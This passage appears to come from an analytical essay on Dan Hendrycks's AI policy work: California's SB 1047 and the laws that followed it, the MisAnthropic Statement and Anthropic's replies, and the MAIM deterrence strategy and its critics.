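Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Fortune called the "Godmother of AI", argued in the magazine that the bill was well-intended but would harm the American AI ecosystem. She called for a "moonshot mentality" and would have preferred federal rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, replied in Fortune with an article that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. In *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), he agrees that federal rules would be better but says Congress was gridlocked. He considers the bill a bare minimum, since it spared smaller companies and mostly matched promises large companies had already made. He argues that turning those promises into law would "level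 the competitive playing field", because companies that kept them would no longer be at a disadvantage to companies that didn't.

Bengio worries that nobody can recall an open model after its release. He cites one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use. He also notes that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a developer could still release a model openly and comply. His argument is less consistent on enforcement. He insists that companies must not "grade their own homework", yet by his own description the bill relied on them to assess their own risks. The annual audits would have only partly solved this problem, since the auditor's task was to check compliance with the bill.

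### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

The audits also caused trouble for Hendrycks, who led one of the bill's sponsors and stood to profit if it passed. In July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose safety tools seemed suited to producing the data auditors would need. Gray Swan had launched publicly that week.

Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company and would never become one. It said Hendrycks would still give up his entire stake, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune reported that he made the same promise on X. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave away at about $20 million. That estimate comes from an admirer, and a newly launched company is hard to value, but even a much smaller sum would be a real sacrifice. The conflict was worth reporting, and divesting was the right way to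 deal with it.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

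Senator Wiener's office complained that these criticisms contradict each other, since the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. But the governor's point about small models was sound. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing power, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, rising only with inflation, so a cheap model would have remained outside the law however dangerous it was.

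Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models, so his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, revived SB 1047's published safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but gives developers 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restores the 72-hour deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. That is a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a model at its main cost threshold. Illinois revived the audits with SB 315, which is the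 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have.

SB 53 left out SB 1047's strictest duties, which were to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk and to keep the ability to shut a model down. A developer can comply with such a law by publishing a modest plan and following it. Publishing the plan helps outsiders notice when a company cuts corners, but it does little to remove the competitive pressure to do so.

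### The MisAnthropic Statement

After the veto, Wiener's office warned that nobody can enforce a company's voluntary commitments. In November 2026 Hendrycks turned to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and presents itself as an AI safety company. CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the share sale was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

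The statement calls on readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin reports three charges from CAIS's announcement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on when to slow down or add safeguards, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
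- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all think a company is dangerous once it persuades itself that everyone would be better off if it dominated. He had made a similar complaint about utilitarians at AI companies in "Suicidal Compassion".

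The statement's wording helps explain how such a group could agree. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as too much regulation and a safety campaigner as too little. It also proposes no rules, so a signature is weak evidence of support for the laws Hendrycks wants. Press reports, including Constantin's and the German *Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth, 2026), emphasized the famous names and the timing.

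### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had addressed much of this a month earlier in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the industry. He believes this works much better if the company is at the frontier. As proof of good faith, he lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons.

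Soares addresses this defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether expecting to be safer than competitors can ever justify building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. On this view, a good safety record doesn't excuse Anthropic unless it is also trying hard to end the race.

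Neither side disputes that Anthropic loosened its scaling policy. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* discusses the argument that a developer with strict commitments would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. It describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development becomes a reason to loosen them further. The charge that Anthropic loosened its policy is the best supported of the three, but Hendrycks's theory predicts that any company under competitive pressure would do the same, so it is an odd reason to single out Anthropic.

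Critics single out Anthropic because of its safety branding, and they have a point here. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company still cited the policy in its defence after a researcher resigned in September 2026 over its risk-taking. By then, the policy no longer committed Anthropic to pause unilaterally.

The lobbying charge is harder to assess. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.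 Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft merely put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted (in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Amodei has since conceded in a post that the clause on state law was too broad. He took responsibility but admitted that he had never read the draft, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). In the same post, he says he believed SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, so he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. He adds that Anthropic later pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states and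 played a key role in passing the one in Illinois.

If this account is accurate, Anthropic has strengthened some bills and weakened others. It would also mean that the head of a company helped design the rules for his own industry, which is in tension with the case for outside rules. Hendrycks was less troubled by Anthropic in 2024, when his TIME essay defended the amended SB 1047 and cited Anthropic's warning about the risks of AI as a reason to pass it.

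### The training delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

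A leading company, newly answerable to shareholders, had held back though no law required it. This counts against any claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But six weeks is short, smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can reverse the decision as easily as it loosened its scaling policy. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

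Amodei doesn't present such delays as a substitute for law. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), he again asked the federal government in the same letter to regulate all frontier AI companies, though his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei and Hendrycks agree that companies need outside rules, but they disagree about how far to trust Anthropic until those rules exist and how much say it should have in writing them.

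## The argument for deterring a race to superintelligence

Laws like California's and New York's apply to companies and don't stop a foreign government from building superintelligence first. A government that fears a rival will get there first has the same reason to hurry as a company with a fast competitor. Hendrycks proposed a remedy in March 2025, in the superintelligence paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang and in the TIME essay that summarises it.

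In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask readers to imagine that China has overtaken American AI labs and is close to recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into an enormous one. The United States would therefore face an existential threat whether or not China could control what it was building, and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect China and Russia to reason the same way about an American project. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

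The argument applies whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals may be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Conquistadors. Either way, the rivals want to stop it. Their options range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying equipment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect sabotage to work because the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most labs is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

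In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the claim that deterrence will arise by default from the claim that states should adopt it as a policy. Hendrycks makes both claims. He thinks states will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, and he wants to make that temptation less dangerous. States would discuss which projects they consider unacceptable, build data centres far from cities and let others inspect them. They would make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, so that a mild act of sabotage doesn't look like the start of a war.

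### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. TIME's print headline, "A Cold War Model for AI", encouraged the comparison.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula that shows how the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike. Suppose a strike costs I to launch and destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π. The attacker wins a prize worth V if the strike succeeds and suffers destruction D if it fails. It breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it should strike only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With made-up values of 1 for I and 100 for D, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is one in ten. An arsenal that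 can survive an attack therefore makes attacking much less attractive.

In the paper's model of the AI race, rivals have no equivalent of a second strike. The winner dominates them in every domain, so they can't punish it afterwards, and if it fails to control its AI, they suffer the disaster too. On these assumptions, rivals can threaten the leader only before it finishes. This supports Hendrycks's emphasis on acting early, but it also makes MAIM harder to operate than MAD. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until it is attacked, while a state practising MAIM must judge from incomplete evidence whether a project is about to succeed.

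In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal response to a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used MAD only to explain the idea, and that MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation. The TIME essay says that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", though "retaliation" here evidently means sabotage of an unfinished project.

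The clarification answers some objections. For example, sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja give up much of the reassurance the Cold War record seemed to offer. They prefer a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Tracking chips and making them at home

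The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and Schmidt want to "treat AI chips more like uranium". The government would keep records of where chips go, require built-in limits on what the most powerful ones can do, and shut down smuggling routes. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz mentions several of the paper's technical proposals, including chips that report their location and resist tampering. He considers export controls an ordinary and wise policy.

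Chips resemble uranium in that a major project needs a lot of them and few companies can make the best ones. But a finished AI model is a file, and a thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, not the thousands that trained it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want companies to guard their models' weights and build in safeguards against misuse.

The third part is competitiveness. Hendrycks and Schmidt call American reliance on Taiwan for AI chips a "glaring vulnerability" and want the United States to design and make more of them at home. This is sensible if a war or blockade might cut off Taiwan, but it is in tension with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects being easy to disrupt. A secure American supply of chips would remove one of the weaknesses Hendrycks and Khoja count on. Protecting weights from thieves would also make American labs harder for foreign agents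 to enter.

### The evidence from virology

Hendrycks's most concrete evidence for nonproliferation comes from biology. In April 2025, CAIS and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, published a study of how well AI models solve practical virology problems. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), his AI Frontiers essay on the results, describes a test of 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists. Many of the questions came from problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the team designed the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. A typical question is about what probably went wrong when growing a virus in a particular type of cell.

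According to Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The essay reports that o3 beat 95% of the experts and the older GPT-4o beat 53%. On two other tests of laboratory protocols, models came close to the experts but didn't beat them. On one of these, ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%.

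Hendrycks argues that the danger has been low because only a few hundred people had trained at top virology programmes, and none of them wanted to start a pandemic. If AI gives the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, he expects the probability of a deliberate release to rise by orders of magnitude. This overstates what the study can show, because making a virus also requires getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, and the study did not test whether a novice could do this with a model's help. Hendrycks acknowledges that no freely available model could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. But scores were rising quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions, and current models are much newer than any in the study.

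The study supports some parts of nonproliferation better than others. The models came from established companies and were available to the public, so better records of chip sales would not have stopped anyone from using them to learn about viruses. The essay recommends filters that block dangerous questions by default, with exceptions for researchers the company has vetted. Hendrycks told Chow that companies could do this through self-regulation, but that some might "drag their feet". Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security went further and said governments should require an evaluation before each new release.

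### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

MAIM depends on good intelligence about rivals' projects. In a hypothetical case, a rival with a 90% chance of detecting a project and an 80% chance of sabotaging it once detected would stop it 72% of the time. If the chance of detection fell to 40%, the rival would stop it only 32% of the time. A second rival with the same odds, acting independently, would raise the chance of stopping the project to 54%, but a well-hidden project would probably fool both.

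Even a 72% chance of failure might not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state and the attempt costs 10. With a 28% chance of success, the expected value is 28 minus 10, or 18, so the state goes ahead. To deter it, sabotage would have to inflict a further loss of more than 25 when the attempt fails, since 72% of 25 is 18.

This is close to an objection that Mazarr made in 2025 with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, his colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They pointed out that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also found the deterrent too weak in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

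Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Rivals would escalate step by step, the state would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. These are the extra losses needed in the example, so the answer partly succeeds. But to impose a loss greater than that of the project itself, rivals might have to attack or punish something else, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say they do not believe a state would carry on despite such a response. They give no evidence for this, and the main drawback of their policy is the risk that a state would carry on.

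The critics also doubt that rivals could detect or stop a project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, that a rival's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM depends on visibility, so the problem counts against it more than against a policy that doesn't require a well-timed attack.

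Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz questions whether sabotage could reliably delay a project even by months, and asks what a few months would achieve. He also expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors. Hendrycks and Khoja's list of weaknesses is a fair answer for the near term, and they argue that fixing those weaknesses would take time and make a state less competitive. A state that feared sabotage might still decide to fix them.

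### Would governments act in time?

Mowshowitz's main objection is that MAIM works only if governments know a good deal about each other's intentions. Each must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will try to stop others from building it, and will either succeed or start an all-out war. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to recognise than a bomb, so a government would find it even easier to ignore.

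Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their job. This explains why a government would have the option of sabotage, but it doesn't show that a president would sabotage a nuclear power based on an uncertain forecast.

States would also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", his term for AI research that runs without human involvement. Abecassis objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if necessary.

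They add that a deterrent can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a grid failure, while a lab that automates its research gradually may reach full automation without any event visible to outsiders.

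### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr and his colleagues feared most that MAIM would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for most of this danger. They think states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that inspections and an agreed ladder of escalation would make them less likely to misjudge one another. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defence.

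Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI development, and protect its data centres and society so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, under which states avoid hardening their AI projects too much, because a well-defended project looks like a bid for dominance.

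Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country can dominate. If he is right, rivals have little reason to strike and resilience is the better policy. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to let one state leap ahead, in which case protecting data centres would not save the others. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could stay competitive by stealing the leading model.

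The estimate of months to years is a difficulty for Hendrycks because a period that long would give rivals time to use sabotage, but also to catch up, steal the model or strengthen their defences. MAIM is most useful if progress is fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but slow enough for the others to notice and react.

### An international halt

Other critics think both sides should stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's main threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored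 facility.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. This is a good objection to a halt that relies on promises, but the proposal by Scher and colleagues includes inspectors and chip tracking. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project, so the proposal has much in common with MAIM. Abecassis begins his critique by recalling that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his own 2023 TIME essay, wanted the parties to a moratorium to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

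Scher and colleagues want governments to agree on a halt first and then enforce it. Hendrycks instead expects the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections and eventually an agreement. He presents MAIM as a way to get through the next few years until they have something more stable. His approach has the advantage that it can start without a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign one.

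Both plans also depend on AI development remaining large enough to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely above the level at which monitoring starts. This is why they would restrict research into better algorithms. Without a similar restriction, MAIM would become harder to operate every year.

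### Reception and the views of governments

The strategy got more attention from security specialists than most of Hendrycks's work. Lawfare's podcast host called MAIM "a provocative new concept", and the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* presented it as a possible source of stability. The CAIS Action Fund, Hendrycks's lobbying arm, told policymakers to implement it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, used it as an example of the hype about military AI. Mazarr criticizes the strategy but considers it probably the most widely discussed proposal for keeping the peace on the way to superintelligence. Scholars were still debating it in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited the paper alongside several of its critics.

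Attention from specialists doesn't show that governments see the danger Hendrycks assumes. According to Mazarr, American officials believe they are ahead and can keep their lead. He adds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way has little reason to sabotage a rival.

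Hendrycks and Khoja say many analysts in the US national security establishment already understand the stakes, and assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. Even if this is true, analysts don't decide whether to attack. Mazarr allows that perceptions could change if a single threshold became apparent and made one side fear strategic defeat, but he expects leaders to notice that progress is gradual and uneven.

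Hendrycks's argument combines two dangers, domination by a rival and loss of control over AI, and a government's response also depends on which one it fears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, and that this becomes more likely as the perceived harm from losing control rises. A government that feared only American dominance would have reason to sabotage American projects and continue its own, but it would have reason to stop both if it feared that nobody could control superintelligence.
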